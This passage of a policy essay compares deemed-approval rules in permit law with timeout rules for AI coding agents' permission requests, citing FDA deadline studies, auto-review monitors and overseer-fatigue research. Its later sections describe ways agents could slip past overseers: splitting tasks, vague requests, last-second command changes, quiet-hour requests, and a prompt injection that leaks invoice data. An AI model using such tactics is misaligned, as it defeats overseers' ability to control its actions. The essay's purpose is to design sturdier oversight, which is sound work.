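| Did officials ask for or agree to a withdrawal? | Water quality certification | Officials can hint instead of writing |
| Will an official sign a statement of what is missing? | CERTAIN Act (proposed) | An honest applicant may be unable to supply it |

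Each of these tests will sometimes punish an honest reviewer or let an obstructive one through.

A single refusal usually can't show why an authority refused, but many refusals might. An overloaded office would refuse more applications when its queue is long, whoever applies, while an obstructive one would refuse the projects it dislikes even in a quiet month. If the applications have real gaps, most applicants who fill them should get approval soon afterwards, and an authority that finds a new objection each time is harder to believe. To check this, an auditor would need the date of every refusal, the reason given and the outcome of any reapplication.

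### Decisions made just before a deadline

If a ban on pausing the clock and on protective denials works, the authority has to review the application in the time it has. Gersen and O'Connell found that deadlines speed up federal agencies, but only modestly. Wu puts their estimate of the speedup at around 100 days on average for regulations. Gersen and O'Connell also found that agencies working to a deadline more often issue interim final rules, which skip the usual step of taking public comments first. They warn that deadlines can lower the quality of decisions.

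Evidence on quality comes from US drug approvals. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees that fund the FDA's reviews, and in return the agency aims to decide at least 90 percent of applications within a set time. For standard drugs, that time was 12 months at first and 10 after 1997. For priority drugs, which offer a significant improvement over existing treatments, it is six months.

The FDA's drug review deadlines do not trigger automatic approval. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* notes that no law requires the agency to meet them. If the FDA is late too often, it risks losing fees that pay its staff, but it still decides whether to approve the drug. Studies of these deadlines can therefore show rushed decisions, but not whether deemed approval leads to protective denials.

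In March 2008, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. By their figures, 14 percent of these drugs were withdrawn or received a black-box warning, the most prominent safety warning on a US drug label, compared with 3 percent of the others.

The FDA found mistakes in the data. Carpenter admitted that his team had missed four or five black-box warnings but replied that many were missing from the agency's own records too. The published correction found safety problems with 15 percent of 88 near-deadline drugs and 5 percent of 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. This made the near-deadline drugs three times as likely as the others to have safety problems, down from almost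 five times before the correction. Only about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second had problems, so a few errors were bound to affect the comparison.

In a later and larger analysis, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) first studied when the FDA approved 1,034 new drugs between 1950 and 2008. For each month of review, they estimated the chance that a drug still waiting would be approved that month. For priority drugs under the six-month deadline, that chance was about eight times as high in month six as in month four, and it fell to a twelfth of its peak by month eight. Reviews from before the deadlines had no such peak. When the limit for standard drugs moved from 12 months to 10, the peak moved with it, which is strong evidence that the deadline caused the peak.

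They then compared what happened to 337 drugs after approval. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a later black-box warning and 6.92 times the odds of withdrawal for safety reasons. They also had more safety alerts. Odds are not quite the same as probabilities. An odds ratio of 3.27 would raise a 5 percent risk to just under 15 percent. The difference on a fourth measure, whether companies stopped selling some dosage forms of a drug, was too small to rule out chance.

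Difficult drugs may take longer to review, and so reach the deadline more often and cause more trouble later whether or not anyone rushes. Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for the disease, the novelty of the treatment, priority status and the company's experience. In a supplementary analysis, they compared near-deadline drugs with drugs approved at the same stage before the deadlines existed, and got similar results. This makes the alternative explanation less convincing, but the study is observational and the drugs could still differ in ways it didn't measure.

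Data from the FDA's advisory committees suggest that the rush causes harm at the end of a review, when the agency settles the wording of the label and how to manage known risks. If so, the FDA may have been right to approve some of the drugs, but with better warnings from the start. A rushed permit office could similarly approve a sound project but leave out necessary conditions.

The study covers only approved drugs, partly because data on unapproved drugs were incomplete. Carpenter and colleagues note that a rejection just before the deadline often sends the work back to the company and poses much less risk to the FDA's reputation than a bad approval. Janet Woodcock, then the FDA's drug chief, defended the agency by telling reporters that it could deny approval "if there is any question about safety", according to CTV News.

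Drugs approved near the deadline turned out to be less safe than the rest, which weakens her defence. If reviewers had rejected every drug they lacked time to examine properly, last-minute approvals should have been no riskier than usual. Some reviewers may well have issued protective denials, but evidently not often enough to prevent hasty approvals.

Regulators can rush reviews even without an official deadline. A later study published by the Cato Institute, a think tank, looked at informal deadlines and the bunching of drug approvals at the end of the month and the year. It estimated that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year, a wide range that calls for caution. The study proposes spreading approvals more evenly, or giving some drugs approved in busy periods a second review before final approval.

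### Cheaper reviews and refunded fees

A legislature can also get more applications reviewed by lowering the authority's cost of review. In the worked example, an authority that cannot pause the clock would review every application if that cost fell from 8 to below 4.5. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Laboratories of Bureaucracy* collects examples of US states trying this.

Staff who handle air pollution permits in Iowa mapped their own process and cut it from 23 steps to seven, reducing the handoffs between people from 18 to four. Some permits that had taken 62 days then took six, and the office cleared a backlog of 600. The time for complex permits fell much less, from 214 days to 180. Applications also arrived more complete, probably because the office had made its requirements clearer, which would leave less reason for incompleteness notices.

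Other states bring in outside reviewers or charge applicants for faster review. After the 2023 wildfires in Hawaii, Maui County hired a private firm to process rebuilding permits, and approvals took about 73 days on average, compared with the county's typical 200. However, permits to rebuild after a fire may be simpler than most, and audits in Honolulu had found quality problems with third-party reviews. In Louisiana, an applicant can pay the overtime of the staff who review its permit. This lowers the authority's costs but makes it partly dependent on the people it regulates, as the FDA is on drug companies.

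Several states refund fees when their agencies miss deadlines. Michigan began refunding part of the fee in 2018, and in 2023 its governor ordered full refunds when agencies miss new processing targets. Pennsylvania and Washington also have refund schemes. If the authority in the worked example had to refund 2 for missing a deadline, it would miss it and pay, since refusing everything costs 4.5. The applicant would get some money and keep waiting. A refund therefore gives an authority no reason to issue protective denials, but a small refund also puts little pressure on it to decide. For certain permits, Michigan's law also provides for automatic approval, which brings back both the pressure to decide and the reason to refuse.

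Public tracking can reveal some forms of delay. Virginia's website shows whether a permit is waiting for the agency or the applicant. Washington publishes two periods for its permits: from receipt until the agency finds the application complete, and from then until the decision. An agency that met its deadlines by finding applications incomplete would have a long first period and a short second one. Publication has not been enough to make Washington faster overall. Its average review time appears to have grown between 2015 and 2023, though this may be because the state received more applications.

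Neither of Washington's periods would show an increase in protective denials, because a refusal ends the wait just as an approval does. An evaluation of deemed approval would need to compare the share of refusals before and after the deadline took effect, and check how many came in the last few days before a decision was due. It would also help to know how many refused applicants later won approval for an unchanged project.

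### Rewards for meeting a deadline

Wu argues that legislatures have relied too much on penalties. An agency that is short of staff and facing a deadline can take people off other important work, miss the date and risk a lawsuit, or rush out a decision that a court is likely to overturn. A bigger penalty makes these options worse without giving the agency a better one. Wu's example is the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform that followed the 2008 crisis, which called for more than 400 regulations within a year. By May 2023, agencies had written 224 of them.

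Wu proposes that Congress reward agencies that issue regulations on time by having courts review the substance of those regulations less strictly than usual, or not at all. Late regulations would face the ordinary standard. An agency could then choose between a quick, imperfect regulation that is likely to survive in court and a slower, more thorough one.

Agencies may make worse decisions if no judge can correct them. Wu replies that agencies have internal checks, that other parts of the government also review important regulations, and that Congress already restricts judicial review in many other areas. Delay can also do harm, and often attracts less attention than a bad decision. This answer is fair in an emergency, when a second-best regulation now may be better than a good one in three years, but it is weaker for routine work.

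The reward works only if agencies can count on it. Gersen and O'Connell wrote that some courts already relax their scrutiny of decisions made under a deadline, but Wu searched federal appeals court decisions and found only two out of 103 that suggested this. Congress would therefore have to write the reward into law. Wu adds that if judges relaxed their review whenever there was a deadline, Congress could weaken the usual safeguards just by setting a short one.

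Wu's proposal concerns regulations. If it were applied unchanged to permits, it would reward protective denials, because a refusal on the last day also meets the deadline. If weaker judicial review reduced the loss for wrongly refusing a sound application from 5 to 2, the loss for refusing everything in the worked example would fall from 4.5 to 1.8.

Wu also sets conditions that some of the permit cases do not meet. Wu considers rewards suitable for agencies that lack resources and broadly share the legislature's aims, and penalties better where the legislature suspects an agency of shirking, as Texas legislators plainly suspected their cities of doing. EPA's new chemicals office is closer to the kind of agency Wu would reward, because it has too few assessors for the work Congress gave it. But after the experience with drugs, it is worrying that a chemical could be cleared in haste with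 no chance of a court challenge.

A reward for permit decisions would have to depend on something that a protective denial lacks, such as written findings on every standard the permit must meet. Producing those findings requires most of a review. In the worked example, with pauses banned, a reward worth more than 3.5 for each documented review would leave the authority better off reviewing an application than refusing it without review, whatever the review decided. The reward could be money for staff. Wu prefers lighter judicial review as the reward because an agency's budget has little to do with any one regulation, but a permit office that decides hundreds of similar applications a year could be paid per review.

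## What AI agents do today when an approval request goes unanswered

Software developers who use AI coding agents also receive a steady stream of requests for approval. A coding agent is a language model with tools for running commands and editing files. It works on a task until it reaches an action it may not take without approval, such as deleting a file or contacting a website. The program that runs the agent then holds the action and asks an overseer, either the developer or a second model, to allow or refuse it. If the overseer does not answer, a timeout rule determines what the agent does next.

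Agents also ask questions about the work itself, such as which database to use for a new project. Products have been more likely to let an agent proceed when such a question goes unanswered than when a request for permission does.

### Unanswered requests for permission

Anthropic (maker of the Claude models), Letta, Qoder and OpenClaw document how long their agents' permission requests stay open.

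| Product | Date of documentation | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Agent SDK (a toolkit for building agents) | November 2026 | The agent waits indefinitely |
| Letta's toolkit | August 2026 | The request stays pending until the application returns a decision |
| Qoder's toolkit | August 2026 | The request fails after 60 seconds, unless the developer has set a longer limit |
| OpenClaw | September 2026 | The approval window lasts ten minutes; what follows is unclear |

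Anthropic's and Letta's toolkits wait and Qoder's gives up, so none of these three lets the action go ahead by default.

Anthropic's toolkit used to have a deadline too. According to earlier documentation, which jaan-to reproduces, the application had 60 seconds to answer a request. After that, the agent would assume a refusal and try a different approach. This let the agent keep working, but a developer who took two minutes to read a request would have found it already refused.

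Waiting does less harm than in the permit cases, because a developer who ignores an agent's request mostly delays their own work. An application built with Anthropic's toolkit can also save the session, shut down and resume when the answer arrives, so the computer running the agent does not have to stay on.

A request can also go unanswered because the application has no way to deliver it to a person. Snowflake's *Handle approvals and user input* specifies that, in that case, a question from its coding agent, Cortex Code, produces an error "instead of silently proceeding".

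### Questions that answered themselves

In mid-2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, found that it no longer always waited for answers to its questions. In *Make Claude Code wait for your answer again* (2026), a developer describes pausing to consider several approaches, then finding that the agent had picked one and started work. After the third time, the developer discovered that Claude Code now chose an answer itself if the user did not reply within 60 seconds.

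Thariq, the Anthropic engineer who made the change, explained in an online discussion that questions had been blocking long jobs unexpectedly. One user there described leaving an agent to work for hours and returning to find that it had stopped early on to ask something. Thariq apologised and wrote that the timer should have been optional and listed in the release notes. Thariq had not designed the questions as a safety gate, but acknowledged that some users had come to rely on them as one.

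By 4 July, Anthropic had turned the timer off by default. Users can still turn it on by setting a waiting time, as Tsukuboshi (2026) explains in *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)*. The developer whose agent continued without an answer published the account on 9 July, after this change, so may have been using an older version.

An automatic answer to a question seems less dangerous than automatic permission to run a command if the agent still needs permission for the commands that follow. But many users have already allowed most commands in advance. For them, a question about whether to keep old customer records could be the last chance to object before the agent deletes them.

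Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can also put a timer on a question. *Codex Auto-Answers Questions?* (Mercer, 2026) describes the timer as an optional field that the model can fill in when it asks. The program showing the question may then resolve it when the time runs out. Users have reported a limit of 60 seconds. Some stopped the timer by instructing the model to leave the field empty, but for others it still appeared. A request for a proper way to turn it off was still open on 31 July 2026. The timer does not apply to requests to run commands. Mercer is a pen name used by Aident, a company that sells tools for connecting agents to other services, so this is a second-hand account from a vendor.

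An agent that sets its own approval timer is roughly like a building permit applicant who sets the town hall's deadline, which real applicants cannot do. The model may choose 60 seconds for a harmless reason, such as keeping a long job moving, but still leave the developer too little time to think. OpenClaw avoids this for its ten-minute approvals because the model cannot change the time limit.

Users of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, have reported a more confusing failure. In *`AskQuestion` tool can return synthetic skip string with highly variable, unpredictable delay*, a user describes questions that closed by themselves after 44 seconds to about three hours. The agent then received a message that the user had skipped the questions and that it should continue with the information it had. The agent could not tell this message from a real skip, and the record would later show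 that the user had chosen to skip when they had not.

In June 2026 another Cursor user complained, in *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior*, that answers sent after a timeout did not reach the model, and asked for a way to make the agent wait indefinitely for a reply. These are individual bug reports, so they cannot show how often the problem occurs.

### How carefully people review requests

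Developers who answer permission requests nearly always approve them. Claude Code users accepted 93 percent, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the share at 97 percent.

A high approval rate does not prove that people have stopped reading, because most requests are for routine commands. OpenAI's reviewing model for Codex, which does not get tired, approves about 99 percent of the requests it receives, as Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues reported in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (2026). Claude Code's users do look harder at the agent's plans for whole tasks, rejecting 39 percent of them, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with than a single command.

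A better test is whether people notice a dangerous request among harmless ones. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured.

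Of the 1,053 testers, 143, or 13.6 percent, refused the command. Auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent. The testers refused six commands that auto mode missed, and the other 110 would have got past both.

The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17 percent early on to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. This drop is stronger evidence of habitual approval than the 97 percent figure, although the testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

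The study probably overstates how careless developers are with their own projects, since the testers had none of their own code at risk. Anthropic published it to support making auto mode the default, and it compares the reviewing model with typical reviewers rather than careful ones. Even so, a developer would have to be several times as attentive as these testers to match the model.

Many users avoid approval requests. As of June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a request. Anthropic counted 5 percent who allowed every command and another 43 percent who allowed any program in a language such as Python, which gives the agent nearly as much freedom. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority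 of Codex users allowed every command beginning with "python".

With such a rule in place, the agent never requests approval for those commands, so no request for them can go unanswered. The developer has approved the commands in advance, without knowing what they will be.

People who approve fewer of an agent's steps may still supervise it by interrupting. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study of millions of interactions in which experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often when something seemed unusual. Interrupting can work well if the person is watching and the agent's mistakes are reversible, but it gives no protection while the person is away, which is also when requests go unanswered.

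A programmer who refuses to let an agent run a command delays their own project, unlike an overloaded permit office, which delays someone else's. Any single command is probably harmless, so approving it is the easiest way to clear the queue. A protective denial therefore makes little sense for an overseer who also wants the work done.

### Handing approvals to a second model

Claude Code asked for approval for every file edit and shell command by default when Anthropic introduced auto mode as a research preview, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans on 14 August 2026. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

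According to Anthropic, an agent in auto mode can read files and edit those in its project without review. The user can also allow other specific commands in advance, but auto mode ignores rules broad enough to let almost anything run. A reviewing model checks all other actions. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve something it should block.

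The review starts with a quick check that errs on the side of blocking, and a slower check then re-examines whatever the first one flagged. In a test on 10,000 actions from Anthropic staff, the quick check alone blocked 8.5 percent of harmless actions, and the two checks together blocked 0.4 percent.

The slower check also lets more dangerous actions through. Anthropic tested the system on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The system missed 6.6 percent of them with the quick check alone and 17 percent, or about nine cases, with both checks. Anthropic conceded that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action.

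In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewing model had identified the danger but wrongly treated something in the session as consent. For example, a user might have asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change without mentioning that this could mean overwriting the project's history. As with deemed approval, the action then goes ahead even though nobody decided to allow it.

Evidence from real use favours auto mode, but less clearly than the experiment does. Anthropic looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3 percent of the manual-approval sessions and 2.4 percent of the auto-mode sessions. A model graded the harm. Users had also chosen their own settings, so people doing riskier work may have preferred manual approval.

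Very few of Codex's approval requests reach a person, because a reviewing model decides most of them. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, a restricted area where the agent may act freely, and 720 needed approval to go outside it. The reviewing model approved 713 and refused seven. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

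A developer who would have received 720 requests therefore receives three. That makes unanswered requests much rarer, but each of the three concerns an action that the reviewing model blocked and the agent could not replace with a safer one. These requests need more thought than a typical one, and may arrive hours after the developer has stopped watching.

The reviewing model can also fail to answer in time. OpenAI's *Auto-review* distinguishes this from a refusal. After a refusal, Codex tells the agent not to seek the same result through a workaround, but to find a substantially safer approach or stop and ask the user. After a timeout, Codex tells the agent that the timeout alone does not prove the action unsafe. It is unclear what then happens to the action, but the agent has more reason to request it again than after a refusal.

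Both companies limit how often an agent can try again after being refused. Codex interrupts the agent's current turn after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. A user who disagrees with a refusal can approve that exact action for one retry, but the reviewing model checks the retry too, and may refuse it again if the policy does not let users override that kind of refusal.

Anthropic requires Claude Code to ask a person after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. If Claude Code is running in a mode where it can't reach anyone, it ends the run. A developer who leaves such a job running overnight may find in the morning that it stopped in the first hour, after three refusals in a row.

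## What the cases imply for timeout rules between AI agents and overseers

A coding job that stops overnight because nobody can approve its next step resembles a building project waiting for a permit. How useful permit law is for writing timeout rules depends on which parts of the comparison hold.

| Premise | Permit applications | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant needs approval before acting | A Texas owner generally cannot record a plat without it | The program running the agent holds the action until the overseer answers |
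| Requests can outnumber what reviewers can handle | In 2022 EPA had two human health assessors for new chemicals | A developer may get hundreds of requests in one session |
| A rule fixes what silence means | Approval, refusal, a lost veto or more waiting | Approval, refusal, waiting or a safer substitute |
| Reviewers can avoid the default without judging the request | Generic refusals, incompleteness notices | Refusing unread requests, asking questions |
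| Applicants can fit their requests to the rule | Large batches, late changes to plans | Splitting a task, changing a command late |
| Delay harms an applicant who has a right to an answer | Owners and companies | Rarely |

The comparison fails on the right to an answer, which is the main reason deemed approval exists.

Whether an agent needs approval also depends on how developers build it. *The Oversight Game* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which an agent chooses at each step whether to act or ask a human overseer, who cannot override it when it acts. No timeout rule helps if such an agent never asks. The rules discussed here assume that a program outside the agent's control holds each action while approval is pending.

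### An applicant with no right to an answer

A Texas city must approve a plat that meets the written requirements, so a city that never answers withholds an approval the owner is legally entitled to. An AI agent has no such entitlement, and its user may refuse a harmless command for a bad reason or drop the task halfway through.

Deemed approval protects citizens from officials who face no consequences for failing to act. A developer who ignores their own coding agent doesn't need that protection. The case for deemed approval is stronger when the overseer is someone other than the agent's user. An employee may wait days for a security team to review her agent's request. Her complaint is fair, but her employer can address it by hiring reviewers or giving her a date for an answer, without letting the agent act on requests that nobody has read.

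An agent can also write a request in seconds, while an owner who files a plat has paid for a survey. Easier requests have already affected open-source projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, where outsiders propose code changes through pull requests and volunteer maintainers decide whether to merge them. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* reports that developers merged about 25 million pull requests in January 2023 and now merge more than 90 million a month. A person still takes about as long to review one as before.

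Unlike a permit applicant, an AI agent can run in many copies. If one wording of a request gets past an overseer, every copy may use it on every other overseer. A limit on each applicant also has little effect if each copy counts as a new applicant.

Finally, companies may train agents on what overseers approve. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) warn that tired overseers may approve quickly and developers may treat those approvals as a sign of good work. Training would then favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, even if no developer intended it. The paper presents this as a risk and does not measure it. A timeout could make it worse, because if the log records unanswered requests as approved, training would reward requests that nobody read.

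### A queue of 100 requests

Suppose an agent sends 100 requests a day and the overseer can read 60. Five percent of the requests are harmful, and the overseer refuses every harmful one they read. If silence means approval, 40 requests are approved unread each day, about two of them harmful.

| If nobody answers | What happens to the 40 unread requests | Harmful actions a day | Harmless actions held up |
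|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | All go ahead | 2 | None |
| Refusal | All fail | 0 | 38 a day |
| Waiting | All stay in the queue | 0 | 38 on the first day, then more |
| Safe fallback | The agent does a safer version of 30, and 10 wait | 0 if the safer versions really are safe | About 10 on the first day |

Refusal lets the agent look for another way to do the task, but it also treats a request that nobody read like one that somebody rejected. Waiting leaves the request pending. If the agent kept sending 100 requests a day, the queue would reach 200 after five days and a new request would wait more than three days. But an agent that cannot continue without answers would send fewer, eventually only as many as the overseer can read. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that on long tasks the agent pause, notify a person by email or Slack, and resume when that person approves.

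A safe fallback is a substitute action that someone has chosen in advance. The agent might draft an email without sending it, or move files to a holding folder instead of deleting them. A payment or a public announcement may have no safe version. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, advises developers to pass an unanswered request to a second reviewer or a manager, or to use a safe fallback. It says the fallback typically means blocking the operation, so in many cases it is the same as refusal. The 30 in the table is an invented figure.

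If the agent splits each task into two requests, it sends 200. The overseer still reads 60, so 140 pass unread and the unread share rises from 40 to 70 percent. If either half alone reveals the danger, an overseer who reads at random misses a harmful task only when both halves go unread. That happens about 49 percent of the time, so about 2.4 of the five harmful tasks go ahead each day. If the overseer must read both halves to see the danger, they catch 9 percent of the harmful tasks, and about 4.6 of the five go ahead.

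Such dangers can arise without deliberate splitting. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor, which looks harmless because the user has approved the auditor as a recipient.

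Splitting helps the agent only if silence means approval. If silence means refusal, a task needs both halves approved, and only about 9 percent of harmless tasks would get through, down from 60 percent. If silence means waiting, the overseer takes 3.3 days instead of 1.7 to clear a day's work. The example assumes that half a task takes as long to read as a whole one. If reading half a task took half as long, the overseer would read 120 of the 200 halves, and the unread share would stay at 40 percent.

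### Careful reading and the meaning of silence

The default outcome also affects whether overseers have reason to read requests carefully. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse an agent's proposed actions, half of which were unsafe. Volunteers who saw only a short description took a median of 16.3 seconds per decision and approved 55 percent of the unsafe actions. Those who saw the user's original instructions, the exact action and the steps that led to it took 33.2 seconds and approved 24 percent.

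The overseer in the example could read all 100 short descriptions in the roughly 33 minutes it takes to read 60 requests with the fuller display. Applying the study's error rates to the five harmful requests gives these totals.

| | All 100 read from short descriptions | 60 read with the fuller display |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests the overseer approves | 2.75 | 0.7 |
| Harmful requests that pass unread if silence means approval | 0 | 2 |
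| Total if silence means approval | 2.75 | 2.7 |
| Total if silence means refusal or waiting | 2.75 | 0.7 |

If unanswered requests are approved by default, a careful overseer prevents hardly any more harm than a hasty one, because harm from the requests left unread offsets nearly all the harm avoided by reading closely. Careful reading cuts the harm by about three quarters if unanswered requests are held instead.

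These totals are rough because the volunteers saw far more unsafe actions than an ordinary overseer would, and people may be less alert when nearly every request is harmless. Most of the improvement came from giving volunteers more information, regardless of its layout. When the same facts appeared in a plain chronological log, volunteers approved 32.5 percent of the unsafe actions, and the study was too small to show with confidence that the fuller display did better.

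### When users switch approvals off

Supporters of approval by silence can reply that waiting harms users too. A user who finds 38 harmless actions blocked every day may switch approvals off, and then all five harmful ones go ahead. This worry is realistic, since in 80 of the 290 reports studied in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), users had let the agent act without asking because the alternative was answering hundreds of prompts per session. Anthropic lists checking in more than necessary on simple tasks among the behaviours that make Claude more annoying and less useful.

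In the example, refusal by default lets through no harmful actions for users who keep approvals on, but five for each user who switches them off. Approval by silence lets through two per user. Approval by silence would therefore cause less harm overall if refusal drove more than 40 percent of users to switch approvals off and approval by silence drove none to do so. Nobody seems to have measured how many users would switch them off.

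Developers can avoid this choice by having agents ask less often, for example by letting them act freely inside a sandbox. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reports that automatic approval inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's prompts by 84 percent. A cut of that size would leave 16 of the 100 requests. The overseer could easily read those, though they would probably need more thought than average.

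Agents can also do other work while they wait. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person who is only sometimes available. Each agent lacks a piece of information, such as a delivery deadline, and can search for it, ask the person, or work on parts of the task that don't depend on it. A question stays open until the person answers it or the agent finds the answer and withdraws it. Wang and colleagues found that an agent with other work to do can be better off asking earlier, since the person may answer before the agent needs the information.

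They also found that no ranking based on each agent separately can always pick the best question to answer first, because every answer makes the other agents wait. In simulations, their method, which estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other, cut costs by an average of 18 to 31 percent compared with three standard rules for when to ask. The model assumes the person always answers correctly, and it covers requests for missing information, not for permission to do something risky. Still, it suggests agents can keep waiting costs down without treating silence as an answer.

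### How overseers and agents would probably respond

The predictions below are inferences from the permit cases and each side's incentives. Only statements with a named source describe observed behaviour.

If silence meant approval, an overseer responsible for preventing harm, such as a company's security team, would probably refuse any unread requests just before they expired. With 40 unread requests, this would block almost the same actions as a rule that treated silence as refusal, but the log would list all 40 as if someone had considered them. A developer overseeing their own project would have less reason to do this.

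Refusing requests in bulk could also lengthen the queue. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that agents are designed to look for another way to proceed after a refusal. If each of the 40 refusals led to one new attempt, the overseer would face 140 requests the next day.

Overseers might also stall by asking questions, though reflexive refusals seem more likely. An incompleteness notice gives a town hall extra weeks because the builder needs that long to produce the missing document. An agent can answer in seconds, so a question would gain the overseer little time unless they asked for something slow, such as a full test run.

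Agents could adapt in several ways if unanswered requests went ahead:

- splitting tasks, so that more requests go unread and each looks harmless
- writing vague requests, such as "clean up old files", which could cover almost any deletion
- changing a command shortly before the time runs out, so that the silence covers something the overseer never saw
- sending requests at quiet hours, when nobody is there to refuse

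Training could produce this behaviour without the agent planning to evade the overseer. If training rewards finished tasks, and tasks are finished more often when the agent sends its requests at two in the morning, it could favour sending them at that hour. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that an agent able to predict what an overseer is unlikely to inspect could time its actions to avoid detection. But a request at two in the morning may also be innocent, for example if a job that started in the evening reached a risky step during the night.

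Other people could exploit the rule through the agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down with approval requests. If silence meant approval, an attacker who planted instructions on a web page could succeed without fooling the reviewer, by making the agent send more requests than the reviewer could answer in time.

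Developers could test these predictions by running the same agent on the same tasks under different defaults. If the agent sent more, shorter or later requests when silence meant approval, the rule would be the likely cause. Developers would also have to train the agent further under each default, because an agent that has not yet learned from a rule may not respond to it.

### Completeness checks and lists of missing items

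France and Texas limit disputes over completeness by publishing lists of required documents. The same idea works better for agents, because a program can check a request instantly and return an incomplete one without using the overseer's time. The list might require the agent to state the exact command, the files or people it affects, and whether the action can be undone.

An agent could still fill in every field with something useless. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* points out that a request to run a short setup script can look routine even though the script could contain any code. Hossain and colleagues therefore take the details from a record of what the agent did, never from the agent's own account. Their system distinguishes requests that break the user's rules from requests that lack evidence. Its strict setting blocks both, so an agent gains nothing by leaving gaps in the evidence.

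It would also help for the overseer to list all missing items at once, since this saves rounds of questions and the agent can usually supply everything together. But the overseer should still be able to raise new objections later, which a Texas city cannot do. Austin's officials worried that redrawn plats could introduce new hazards, and an agent can redraw its plan in seconds.

### Pauses, resets and changed requests

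Permit applicants usually do better with a pause than a reset, but for an agent's request a reset seems better. Suppose the overseer has ten minutes to decide and asks a question in the ninth, and the agent answers five seconds later. If the clock only paused, the overseer would have about a minute to read the answer and decide. A reset gives them ten minutes, and the user waits at most nine minutes longer.

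The clock should restart whenever an agent changes its request. French law usually doesn't restart it for minor adjustments to a building application, since that could delay the builder by months. A restart delays an agent by only minutes, so there is no need to argue over whether its change was minor.

The approval must also apply only to the version the overseer saw. Hossain and colleagues tie each approval to the details the reviewer read and check again if those details change. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), a catalogue of design decisions for the programs that run agents, recommends giving each request its own number and rejecting an answer if its number is unknown or the request already has an answer. Otherwise an overseer could click "allow" on one request and approve another that had just replaced it on the screen.

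### Caps on open requests

In June 2026, GitHub (2026) began letting maintainers limit how many pull requests an outside contributor can have open at once. A contributor who reaches the limit must close one or get one merged before opening another. Pull requests opened by an AI agent count toward its user's limit, so people can't get around it by running more agents. Trusted contributors can be exempt.

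GitHub quotes maintainers who say the limits help, but it gives no figures on how much time they save. It also acknowledges that a limit in each project doesn't stop someone from sending pull requests to hundreds of projects at once, and it is exploring controls that would work across projects. A company with many agents and many overseers would similarly need a cap that covers all of them.

GitHub's cap works because a pull request normally stays open until somebody closes or merges it. A cap does much less when combined with a short timeout, because each request that expires makes room for another. If an agent may have 20 requests open and each expires after ten minutes, it can send 120 an hour, twice what the overseer in the example can read in a day. If requests stay open until the overseer answers them, an agent with 20 open has to wait for an answer before it can send another.

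A cap also gives agents a reason to combine requests, just as wireless companies put many poles into one application. A single request might then contain a harmful command among 30 harmless ones. The cap therefore needs either a limit on request size or a rule that risky actions be requested separately.

### Warnings and the power to reverse

A warning like New York's can be unfair to an applicant because it gives the authority one more chance to refuse, but an overseer may need that chance. Joshi describes a version with no deadline, in which the request waits and the person gets one reminder. Joshi recorded how five programs handled unanswered requests, and four waited indefinitely, though Joshi did not record the program versions or test dates.

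In the example, warnings would add 40 notifications a day for an overseer who is already behind. They would help more when the overseer had forgotten a request than when the overseer was overloaded. A countdown could also make reviews worse. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) notes that review quality can fall when requests are too frequent or come with time pressure. Drugs the FDA approved just before its deadlines had more safety problems later.

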